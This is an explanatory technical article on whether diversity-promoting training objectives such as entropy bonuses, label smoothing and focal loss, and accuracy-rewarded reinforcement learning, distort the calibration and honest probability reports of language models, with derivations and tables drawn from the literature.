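# Diversity-promoting objectives and honest probability reporting in language models

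## What does it mean for a language model to report a probability honestly?

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers often want varied results, since a model that produces the same story or solution every time is dull to use and hard to improve. They therefore train or sample models in ways that spread probability more evenly across possible outputs. One common method is the entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that grows as the model's output becomes more varied. But people who rely on a model's answers want diagnoses given a probability of 60%, for example, to be right about 60% of the time. Whether promoting variety interferes with this depends on what makes a probability honest. Statisticians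 worked out much of the answer for weather forecasters long before anyone asked the question about language models.

### Scores that reward the true number

Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and a forecaster who knows this earns a payment that depends on her forecast and on the weather. The payment scheme is a scoring rule, a function that scores a reported probability distribution once the outcome is known. Write p for the true distribution, q for the reported one and S(q, i) for the score when outcome i happens. The expected score is Σ pᵢ S(q, i). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting the truth, q = p, maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does.

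Two strictly proper rules are widely used. The log score is ln qᵢ, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The Brier score is −Σⱼ (δᵢⱼ − qⱼ)², where δᵢⱼ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others, so it penalises the squared distance between the forecast and a perfect one. The table gives expected scores for four possible reports when the true chance of rain is 70%. It also includes two tempting alternatives, accuracy and the linear score. Accuracy is 1 if the outcome with the highest reported probability happens, and half that in a tie. The linear score is the probability given to what happened.

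| Reported chance of rain | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.76 | −∞ |
| Brier score | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Linear score | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

For a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, the expected log and Brier scores both peak at a report of 70%. If the forecaster reports q, the expected log score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), whose slope, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7. The expected Brier score is −0.42 − 2(q − 0.7)², so any departure from 70% lowers it. Expected accuracy is the same for every report above 50%. Accuracy is therefore proper, because no report beats the honest one, but not strictly proper, because a report of 100% does equally well. The linear score is worse because it rewards exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman,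 2024) gives an example in which a forecaster who believes in 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain expects a score of 0.54 from reporting those probabilities and 0.70 from reporting 100% sun.

The log score is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) shows that it is essentially the only proper score with this property. Every proper local score has the form a ln qᵢ + f(i), where qᵢ is the probability given to the outcome i that happened, a is a constant, and f depends only on the outcome, so the forecaster cannot influence it. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives a short argument for a smooth score g. Truth-telling is optimal for all true probabilities only if x·g′(x) is the same at every probability x, which is true only of multiples of the logarithm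 plus a constant. The argument needs at least three possible outcomes. With only two, such as rain and no rain, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so the Brier score is local too.

Locality matters for language because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of T, there are up to V^T of them, and a Brier score over whole texts would require the squared probability of every one. The log score needs only the probability of the text in the training data. Since a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, its log score is the sum of the tokens' log scores. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is why next-word training uses the log score. The log score is convenient but not necessary, since Shao and colleagues also trained models with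 the Brier score by applying it one token at a time, which requires summing only over the vocabulary.

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero only when they are equal, and the order of p and q matters. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, derive both from the log score, whose expected value is −H(p) − KL(p‖q) when outcomes follow p and the forecaster reports q. The entropy term is the expected loss that uncertainty makes unavoidable, 0.61 for the 70% forecast. The KL term is the additional expected loss from misreporting, 0.15 for a forecaster who says 90%.

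Temperature is a number T that changes a distribution p into one proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 2 a 70/30 split becomes roughly 60/40, and at T = 0.5 it becomes roughly 84/16. Raising the temperature at sampling time is the easiest way to get more varied text from a trained model.

### Calibration and its limits

Nobody can observe the true chance of rain on a single day, so checking a forecaster requires pooling many days. A forecaster is calibrated when its stated or implied probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Evaluators usually summarize miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort forecasts into bins by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a typical case.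 A language model's forecasts were correct 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93, and only 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. Its stated probabilities below 0.5 were nearly accurate, and its ECE over ten bins was 0.093.

A low ECE does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not tell people which days are more likely to be wet. Suppose a quarter of days have a 90% chance of rain and the rest have a 10% chance. A second forecaster who can tell these days apart and reports those chances is also perfectly calibrated. Both forecasters have an ECE of zero, but the second has a better average Brier score, −0.18 against −0.42. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, ran a similar simulation over 10,000 rounds, and a forecaster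 who ignored the day's information passed a standard calibration check as easily as an ideal one. They concluded that forecasts should be as sharp, meaning as concentrated, as calibration allows. Proper scores take account of both calibration and sharpness.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li et al., 2024) distinguishes confidence calibration, which concerns only the top answer, from the stronger distribution calibration, which requires the whole reported distribution to match the frequencies. Much of the evidence on language models concerns confidence calibration. A model could be calibrated in that sense and still have very wrong proportions among its runner-up answers, which are the ones a diversity objective acts on.

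### How training shapes the probabilities

Pretraining teaches the model to predict each next token in a very large body of text, using the log score. Developers then usually fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, still using the log score. Up to this point the objective is strictly proper, so a perfect learner would reproduce the probabilities of its training text.

Preference training changes the objective. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that predicts people's judgements of the language model's responses, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn more predicted reward. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a test, such as whether the final number matches an answer key or whether a program runs correctly. In both cases developers commonly add a KL penalty for departing from the reference model, the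 model from which reinforcement learning starts. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that these rewards are assigned to single outputs rather than to a distribution, so without the penalty the best policy puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response. Maximising reward is therefore not a strictly proper objective.

### Where to read a model's probability

Unlike a weather forecaster, who announces one number, a language model has at least three places to look for a probability: its token probabilities, its answer distribution and its stated confidence.

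Token probabilities, the model's raw output, work well for a multiple-choice question, where the entire answer is a single letter, but poorly for an open question, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might put 40% on "Paris", 30% on "It's Paris", 20% on a full sentence naming Paris and 10% on Rome. The model's total probability of answering Paris is then 90%, even though no single string gets more than 40%.

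That nine in ten is part of the model's answer distribution, which gives the probability of each distinct answer, whatever its wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimated this distribution by sampling 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and grouping those with the same meaning. In more than 650 experiments, models with only pretraining were nearly always well calibrated in this sense when they answered directly, while models with further training were often overconfident.

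Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why training a model to predict tokens should calibrate its answers. Suppose that on some set of questions a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer on those questions would improve the log score. They prove that a model is calibrated on its top answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind improves the score. They assume, with partial support from theory, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. This assumption fails where the model cannot predict its own answer before working it out, and pretrained models did lose calibration on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step.

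Stated confidence is a probability the model writes in words or digits about its own answer. Band and colleagues give the example "I estimate that the correct diagnosis is Condition A with 60% confidence". Developers can train this text like any other, and it need not match the other two readings. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured stated confidence and token-probability confidence on the same questions. On average, stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy.

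Studies disagree about which reading deserves more trust. According to the survey in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues (2024) preferred token probabilities for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) preferred agreement among samples. The ranking can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) favours agreement among samples, which had the best Brier score of the signals it compared but took about ten times as much computation as asking the model how sure it is. A claim that a training method "harms calibration" therefore means little unless it specifies which of the three readings got worse.

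### What the probability is about

Whether a probability is honest also depends on what it is meant to measure. Wagner and Abend use the question of whether the Earth is flat or round. A model could honestly report the share of relevant texts in its training data that say "flat". It could instead report the share of people who say so, and give "flat" about 10%, roughly the figure for American adults in a 2022 survey. Or it could report the chance that "flat" is correct, which is effectively zero.

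These targets also differ in ordinary cases. People seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana, so text over-represents green ones, and a model that matches the text has the same skew. Similarly, a model trained on many raters' preferences might learn that 60% of them favour one answer over another. That figure can accurately describe the raters' preferences without establishing which answer is right. Wagner and Abend criticise research that treats the share of annotators choosing a label as the probability that the label is correct.

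Under a strictly proper score, a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities of whatever process supplies the outcomes, whether that is documents, raters or an answer key. The score doesn't determine which of these should be the target. A pretrained model that gives green bananas too much probability, compared with how common they are in the world, may still be honestly reporting how often they appear in its documents.

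The spread of a model's sampled answers reports uncertainty only if someone reads it that way, because a sampled answer may be a forecast or a choice. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model must call the next toss. If the model says "heads" in 70% of its samples, the samples together report the coin's bias correctly, but the individual calls are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it always says "heads", it is right 70% of the time. Rewarding correct calls therefore encourages the model to give the same answer every time, which isn't dishonest about the coin's bias because the model was asked to call the toss.

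Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often make a category error when they call instruction-trained models overconfident, because those models' output probabilities were never supposed to match the chance of being correct. For probabilities about the world, they recommend asking the model to state them outright, since the accurate answer to "how likely?" is also the honest one. They concede that models often state such probabilities badly.

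The results for pretrained models count against the broadest version of the argument. Their answer distributions tracked the chance of being correct on trivia and mathematics, even though nobody had asked for a probability. Training with the log score had made those samples usable as a forecast. Reward-based training does not guarantee this, so the objection is much stronger for models that have been through it. When a request has no correct answer, as with a story or a random number, the variety among samples does not measure the chance of being right, and calibration in the sense of correctness does not apply.

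### Calibration and belief

In everyday speech, an honest person says what she believes, whether or not she is right. Calibration instead requires reported probabilities to match how often the answers are correct. If a model's internal state indicates 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, reporting 90% is sincere but miscalibrated. Reporting 60% would be calibrated, but it would not express the internal state.

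*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term faithful calibration for agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its intrinsic confidence. For each assertion in a response, the measure finds the gap between how decisive the wording seems to a human reader and how confident the model is internally, then subtracts the average gap from 1. If a response makes one assertion that sounds 95% sure and the model's internal confidence in it is 60%, the response scores 0.65, whether or not the assertion is true.

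Measuring the internal side is hard. One method is a probe, a small statistical model that predicts from a network's internal activity whether its answer will prove correct. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a probe reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, less than half that of the stated probabilities. The two were almost equally good at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones, so the stated probabilities fell short of the probe mainly in their scale. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the internal direction associated with accuracy and the one associated with stated confidence went from weakly aligned to sharply opposed. Both results show that the network contained information about likely errors that did not reach the text. They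 don't show that the model believed one thing and said another, because researchers fit a probe to the actual outcomes, and it may extract a signal that the model itself never uses.

A human forecaster judged by a strictly proper scoring rule maximises her expected score by reporting what she believes, because she calculates that expectation from her own beliefs. When a language model is trained, the outcomes come from data, and the optimiser adjusts the model's output towards the frequencies in that data without reference to any belief. If the training objective is strictly proper, the model's probabilities match those frequencies at the optimum. The score alone cannot show whether the probabilities also express something the model believes, because that depends on the model's internals.

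## What happens when a diversity term is added to a loss that already rewards honesty?

Fine-tuning usually shows a language model a single response to each prompt. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that, on a small dataset, this encourages the model to concentrate on the few responses it has seen and ignore other plausible ones. Developers respond by adding a diversity term, such as an entropy bonus, or by using a modified loss with a similar effect. A loss is a score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The log score has its optimum at the true probabilities, so any change to the loss that moves the optimum moves it away from those probabilities.

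Adding an entropy term to a smooth, strictly proper score moves the optimum away from the honest report, unless the true probabilities are all equal. The expected score peaks at the honest report, so a small departure barely lowers it. Entropy does not peak there, so a small step towards an even spread raises entropy by more than it lowers the score. How far the optimum moves and which outcomes gain probability depend on the form and strength of the added term.

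### The confidence penalty

The simplest diversity term is entropy itself. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, took the idea from reinforcement learning, where entropy bonuses encourage exploration, and applied it to supervised training as a "confidence penalty". With p for the true distribution and q for the reported one, the model maximises

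Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ + βH(q),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best report, add a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the slope in each qᵢ to zero:

pᵢ/qᵢ − β(ln qᵢ + 1) = λ.

Multiplying by qᵢ and summing over all outcomes gives λ = 1 + βH(q) − β. Substituting this back gives

pᵢ = qᵢ[1 + β(ln qᵢ + H(q))].

The objective is concave, so this solution is its only maximum. −ln qᵢ measures how surprising outcome i is under the report, and H(q) is the average surprise. The bracket is less than 1 for outcomes that are more surprising than average, so the model overstates their probabilities. It understates the probabilities of outcomes that are less surprising than average.

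With two outcomes, the equation reduces to p = q + βq(1 − q) ln(q/(1 − q)). If the true chances are 90% and 10%, a penalty of β = 0.1 lowers the reported chance of the likelier outcome to 88%, and β = 1 lowers it to 71%. Pereyra and colleagues chose the strengths that performed best on validation data, which ranged from 0.1 for a dataset of small photographs to 2 for language modelling and 2.5 for translation. At β = 2, an ideal learner would report the 90% chance as 64%.

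Even impossible outcomes get some probability. Setting pᵢ = 0 in the equation gives qᵢ = e^(−1/β − H(q)), which is less than 0.005% per outcome for β = 0.1. But a language model has many impossible outcomes, so these small probabilities can add up. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and only one of them can come next, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives that token about 78% and divides the other 22% among tokens that can't occur.

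*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding an entropy bonus to the log score raised the probabilities of unlikely tokens, and that the fine-tuned model sometimes produced nonsense. The log score raises the probabilities only of tokens that appear in the data, while the entropy bonus raises those of all rare tokens, whether or not they make sense. The paper's alternative, GEM, defines data matching and entropy jointly over the model's own distribution to avoid this imbalance.

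Pereyra and colleagues also tried a penalty that applies only when entropy falls below a threshold. If the true distribution has more entropy than the threshold, the honest report incurs no penalty and remains optimal. The penalty therefore distorts only predictions that should be confident. They got comparable results without the threshold in most experiments and kept the simpler version.

### Label smoothing

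Label smoothing changes the training labels and leaves the score alone. An ordinary label puts all the probability on the outcome that occurred. A smoothed label puts 1 − ε there and spreads the remaining ε evenly over all m outcomes. The expected score becomes Σ[(1 − ε)pᵢ + ε/m] ln qᵢ, which is an ordinary log score for a different truth. The best report is therefore

qᵢ = (1 − ε)pᵢ + ε/m.

With two outcomes and ε = 0.1, a 90% chance becomes 86%.

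Li, Dasarathy and Berisha (2020) point out in *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* that label smoothing has the same expected effect as randomly changing some of the labels. With ten outcomes and ε = 0.1, it is equivalent to giving 9% of the examples a wrong label. The model in effect learns to report honest probabilities for the corrupted dataset. It gives 91% to an outcome that is certain to happen but still gives 10% to one with a 10% chance, so the distortion is greatest where the right answer is clearest. Li and colleagues therefore recommend less smoothing for clear cases and more where the classes overlap.

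The same method works with scores other than the logarithm. Shao and colleagues define score smoothing, which gives the actual outcome's score a weight of 1 − ε and the average score over all possible outcomes a weight of ε. They prove that if the original score is strictly proper, only the smoothed distribution maximizes the expected smoothed score. But the incentive to predict that distribution can be very weak. In their example with 100 labels, one of them certain, and ε = 0.1, a model that predicts the unsmoothed distribution has an expected smoothed Brier score of 0.802, against 0.812 for one that predicts the smoothed distribution. With the log score, the first model's expected score would be minus infinity. Shao and colleagues therefore add a logarithmic term for any label whose probability falls below ε/m (m is the number of labels), which strengthens the incentive without moving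 the optimum.

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty are closely related. Up to constants, the confidence penalty adds β·KL(q‖u) to the loss and label smoothing adds β·KL(u‖q), where u gives every outcome the same probability and β = ε/(1 − ε). *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) defines a continuous family of penalties with these two at its ends. On a large German–English translation task, the confidence penalty raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 31.1 to 31.6. Label smoothing raised it to 31.7, and an intermediate penalty raised it to 32.0. After tuning, the choice of penalty made little difference.

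Meister and colleagues nevertheless advise against label smoothing for language, because it penalizes any zero probability infinitely and a good model should be able to assign zero probability to ungrammatical text. The confidence penalty is finite at zero, but zeros still aren't optimal, because entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability increases from zero. This is why the impossible tokens in the earlier calculation received some probability.

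### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the log score of the outcome that occurred by (1 − qᵢ)^γ, so examples that the network already predicts confidently contribute little to training. At γ = 0 it is the ordinary log loss. Computer-vision researchers introduced it for object detection, and *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* considers it a neglected option for language models. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) proves that focal loss is never less than KL(p‖q) − γH(q). Lowering the loss therefore tends to favour higher entropy as well as a closer fit, even though focal loss has no separate diversity term.

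*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) derives the report that minimizes expected focal loss. This report keeps the outcomes in the right order, so a classifier that picks the likeliest one loses no accuracy. But focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. The top reported probability is always too low when it is between 0.5 and 1, and too high when it is small enough. The exceptions are distributions that divide the probability equally among some outcomes and give the rest none, for which the optimal report is correct.

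At γ = 1, the model overstates the probability of its top outcome when the reported probability is at most e⁻² (about 0.14) and understates it when the reported probability is at least e⁻¹ (about 0.37). Between these values, whether it overstates or understates depends on the other outcomes. For example, if one of 1,000 outcomes has a 12.2% chance and the others share the rest equally, the model minimizes the loss by reporting 13.5% for that outcome. A language model choosing among many plausible next words may well be in the range where focal loss slightly concentrates an already varied distribution. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that the entropy bound does not predict this.

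The next table gives the best report for the likelier of two outcomes under each objective.

| Objective | True chance 60% | True chance 90% | True chance 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score alone | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | just under 1 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

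Focal loss distorts a 90% chance more than any other entry in the table, yet it leaves certainty alone.

### Recovering the true probabilities

These distortions lose no information at the optimum. Someone who knows the form and strength of the term can work back from the report to the truth. For the confidence penalty, the equation derived above already gives pᵢ in terms of the reported probabilities. For label smoothing, the inversion is

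pᵢ = (qᵢ − ε/m)/(1 − ε),

which turns the report of 0.86 back into 0.90. For focal loss, Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the truth is

pᵢ = [qᵢ/φ(qᵢ)] / Σⱼ [qⱼ/φ(qⱼ)], where φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v ln v.

This correction divides each reported probability by φ and rescales the results to sum to 1. None of these corrections requires extra data or changes which answer ranks first.

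Recovering the model's probability from its report requires knowing the strength of the diversity term as well as its form. A reported 0.71 could mean 71% from a model trained on the log score alone, or 90% from one trained with a confidence penalty of β = 1, and a reader can't tell which from the number itself. Some losses can't be inverted. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give the example of the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, whose optimum identifies the most likely class but doesn't preserve its probability.

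The formulas also assume that training has reached the optimum. If a label-smoothed network assigns an outcome a probability below ε/m, the inversion returns a negative probability, a sign that the assumption has failed. In an artificial three-class problem where Charoenphakdee and colleagues knew the true probabilities, their correction removed nearly all the error. It also improved calibration on a large set of photographed house numbers, but it made the calibration of standard networks worse on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images in ten classes.

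### Why a dishonest loss can improve calibration

The same puzzle appears in the language-modelling results of Pereyra and colleagues. A confidence penalty of β = 2 reduced perplexity on unseen text from 78.4 to 74.7. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per word, so the network trained with the penalty had a better log score on that text than one trained on the log score alone.

The log score rewards matching the training data, in which most inputs appear once, with one label. If a network can treat each input separately, it scores best on that dataset by reporting 100% for every recorded label. A network that generalises has to pool similar inputs, and a label's frequency among them can be well below 100%. A large network trained for long enough can partly memorise and partly generalise, and the memorisation makes it too confident on new inputs.

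Mukhoti and colleagues observed this in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Late in training, the log loss kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images. All of the increase came from misclassified images, as the network became more certain of its wrong answers. Its ECE also rose. With focal loss, the loss on misclassified images rose much less.

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, explain the improvement by proving that focal loss can be split into two parts: a fixed map that raises the confidence of the network's probabilities, and a proper loss applied to the result. The proper loss rewards honesty in the mapped probabilities, so the network's own probabilities are underconfident on the training data. At γ = 2, for example, the network assigns a little over 62% to an outcome with an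 80% chance. Overfitting makes the network overconfident on new data, so the two errors partly cancel there.

In their measurements, the balance shifted as γ grew. They found the temperature that best calibrated each trained network, where a value above 1 means the network was overconfident and a value below 1 means it was underconfident. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, the best temperature was 1.45 for the log loss. For focal loss, it was 1.15 with γ = 1, 0.91 with γ = 3 and 0.65 with γ = 7, so the errors cancelled somewhere between γ = 1 and γ = 3. On a harder image set they almost cancelled at γ = 3, where the best temperature was 0.98, but on CIFAR-10 the same setting left the network underconfident, with a best temperature of 0.77.

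If the distortion offsets overfitting, its best strength, γ, should increase with the size of the network and decrease with the amount of data. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found both patterns. On CIFAR-10, the best γ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network. When they trained the 110-layer network on a tenth of the data, the best γ rose to 3. On most of 30 other datasets, focal loss without the correction gave worse calibration than log loss, as the theory predicts when overfitting is mild.

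The diversity term therefore does help, but only by offsetting an error whose cause it leaves in place. A strength that calibrates one network can make another underconfident, so developers have to tune it on data held out from training. Pretraining on so much text leaves less room for memorisation, which is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that pretrained language models are well calibrated. Fine-tuning uses far smaller datasets, which leave more room for memorisation.

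### Label smoothing in large language models

Fine-tuning on instructions tends to make language models overconfident, and label smoothing often corrects much of that overconfidence. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing (ε = 0.1), and gave each model three multiple-choice tests. Smoothing lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in all 27 comparisons and changed accuracy by about a percentage point at most. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.012 for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.341 to 0.020 for a 2-billion-parameter model.

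Smoothing helped much less in Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to a large vocabulary combined with a small internal representation, which limits how concentrated the output probabilities can become. Such a model has less overconfidence to correct, and more smoothing can't correct underconfidence. The result fits the offsetting explanation, in which the distortion is useful only when it cancels an opposite error.

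The effect also appears in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested models in 42 languages on a translated version of MMLU. In Yoruba, which was not in the fine-tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Averaged over the languages, fine-tuning one small model on a popular instruction dataset raised its ECE from 0.051 to 0.317 and cut the entropy of its answers by nearly half. With smoothing, the ECE was 0.044 and the entropy was close to its original level. On a harder test in 29 languages, smoothing helped less, and it lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's ECE only from 0.163 to 0.148.

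These multilingual tests also favor label smoothing because they rescale the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 1, which discards nearly all the probability that smoothing gives to the rest of the vocabulary. At the optimum with ε = 0.1, that is close to 10% of the total probability at every step. The tests therefore capture the reduction in overconfidence but hardly any of the harm from this extra probability, which would appear when the model writes freely and samples from its full distribution.

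Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that the overconfidence came mostly from training examples the model already knew. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on familiar science questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. On unfamiliar questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. They therefore applied the diversity term only to examples on which the model's loss was already low. Label smoothing used this way reduced ECE on the science questions from 11.2% to 2.5% and slightly raised accuracy. On questions about ambiguous pronouns, the confidence penalty likewise reduced ECE from 14.8% to 1.0%. Applying the same terms to every example lowered accuracy, because the model still needed to learn the unfamiliar ones.

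This differs from Li and colleagues' advice to smooth clear cases least because the two methods address different errors. Li and colleagues wanted to limit how far the training labels depart from the true frequencies. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop a network from becoming more confident once it had nothing left to learn, a point it reaches soonest on easy examples.

A model's confidence can also become less informative while its ECE falls. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, studied systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low. Across a range of large tasks and network designs, label smoothing consistently made confidence worse at separating correct predictions from mistakes. Their gradient analysis shows that smoothing holds down the top score more when a prediction is likely to be right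 than when it is likely to be wrong. The harm comes from the way real networks learn, since at the ideal optimum smoothing would keep predictions in the same order of confidence, because (1 − ε)p + ε/m always rises with p. A hospital that sent a smoothed model's least confident diagnoses to a doctor could miss more of the errors, even though the model's average confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

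## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning lose both diversity and calibration?

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually rewards correct answers instead of accurate probabilities. A model earns the most reward by always giving its most likely answer, so maximising the reward removes variety from its samples, and with it information about the model's uncertainty.

### Accuracy as a reward

Suppose a model gives answer i with probability qᵢ, and that answer is correct with probability pᵢ. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the expected reward is

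Σ pᵢqᵢ.

This is the expected linear score, an improper rule under which a forecaster gains by exaggerating. Suppose two answers have a 70% and a 30% chance of being correct, and the model gives the likelier one with probability q. The expected reward is then 0.3 + 0.4q. Each percentage point moved to the likelier answer adds 0.004, whatever the current value of q, so the reward keeps rising until q reaches 1. With more answers, moving probability to one that is more likely to be correct always raises the expected reward. The optimum therefore puts all the probability on the likeliest answer, or splits it in any proportion among answers that tie exactly for likeliest.

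The same arithmetic discourages a model from admitting ignorance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues (2025), who observe that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 on average and an abstention scores zero, so the best policy never abstains.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the resulting collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, whereas researchers often blame too little exploration or too weak a penalty. In an idealised version of training, each step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(ηpᵢ), where η is a small step size and pᵢ is the answer's chance of being correct, then rescales the total to 1. The odds between two answers therefore grow by a factor of exp(η(p₁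 − p₂)) at every step. An answer with a 51% chance of being correct eventually displaces one with a 49% chance, although this takes 20 times as many steps as it would at 70% and 30%.

### What p means when a question has one answer

The year a particular bridge opened is a fixed fact, so a 70% probability for it reflects which questions the model can tell apart. Suppose the model has learned nothing that separates 1,000 questions about minor bridges, and the earlier of two candidate years is correct for 700 of them. It has to use the same probabilities for all 1,000, so its average reward is Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of those questions on which answer i is correct and qᵢ is the probability that the model gives answer i. As with the biased coin, always choosing the more likely answer gets the most right.

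If further training lets the network tell the bridges apart, p becomes 0 or 1 for each question. Accuracy and the log score then have the same optimum, which is to give the right year every time. They conflict only where uncertainty remains after learning. Calibration has to be judged on new questions, since a large network can memorise its training answers.

### Adding the KL penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model. Write πᵢ for the reference model's probability of answer i, rᵢ for that answer's expected reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The objective becomes

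Σ qᵢrᵢ − β Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/πᵢ).

Setting the slope in each qᵢ equal to a Lagrange multiplier λ gives rᵢ − β ln(qᵢ/πᵢ) − β = λ. Solving for qᵢ gives the optimum,

qᵢ* = πᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of πᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) over all answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that any other distribution q falls short of the best attainable value by exactly β·KL(q‖q*). The optimum is therefore unique, and maximising the penalised reward amounts to fitting the model to q*.

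When the reward is accuracy, rᵢ = pᵢ. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model is perfectly calibrated on the bridge questions, giving one answer 70% of the time and the other 30%. Training changes the odds of the more likely answer to (0.7/0.3) × exp(0.4/0.1), or about 127 to 1, so the trained model gives that answer 99.2% of the time. Its expected accuracy rises from 58% to 70%, but its expected log score falls from −0.61 to −1.46. The next table gives the optimum for three calibrated reference models choosing between two answers.

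| Reference probability of the likelier answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 77% | 99.996% |
| 70% | 78% | 99.2% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.996% | over 99.99% |

A calibrated reference model stays calibrated only if exp(pᵢ/β) is the same for every answer to which it gives nonzero probability, which requires those answers to be equally likely. Someone who knew β could in principle work back from 99.2% to 70%, but in practice they would need a great many samples, because a model at 99.2% gives the same answer in all of 50 samples about two-thirds of the time.

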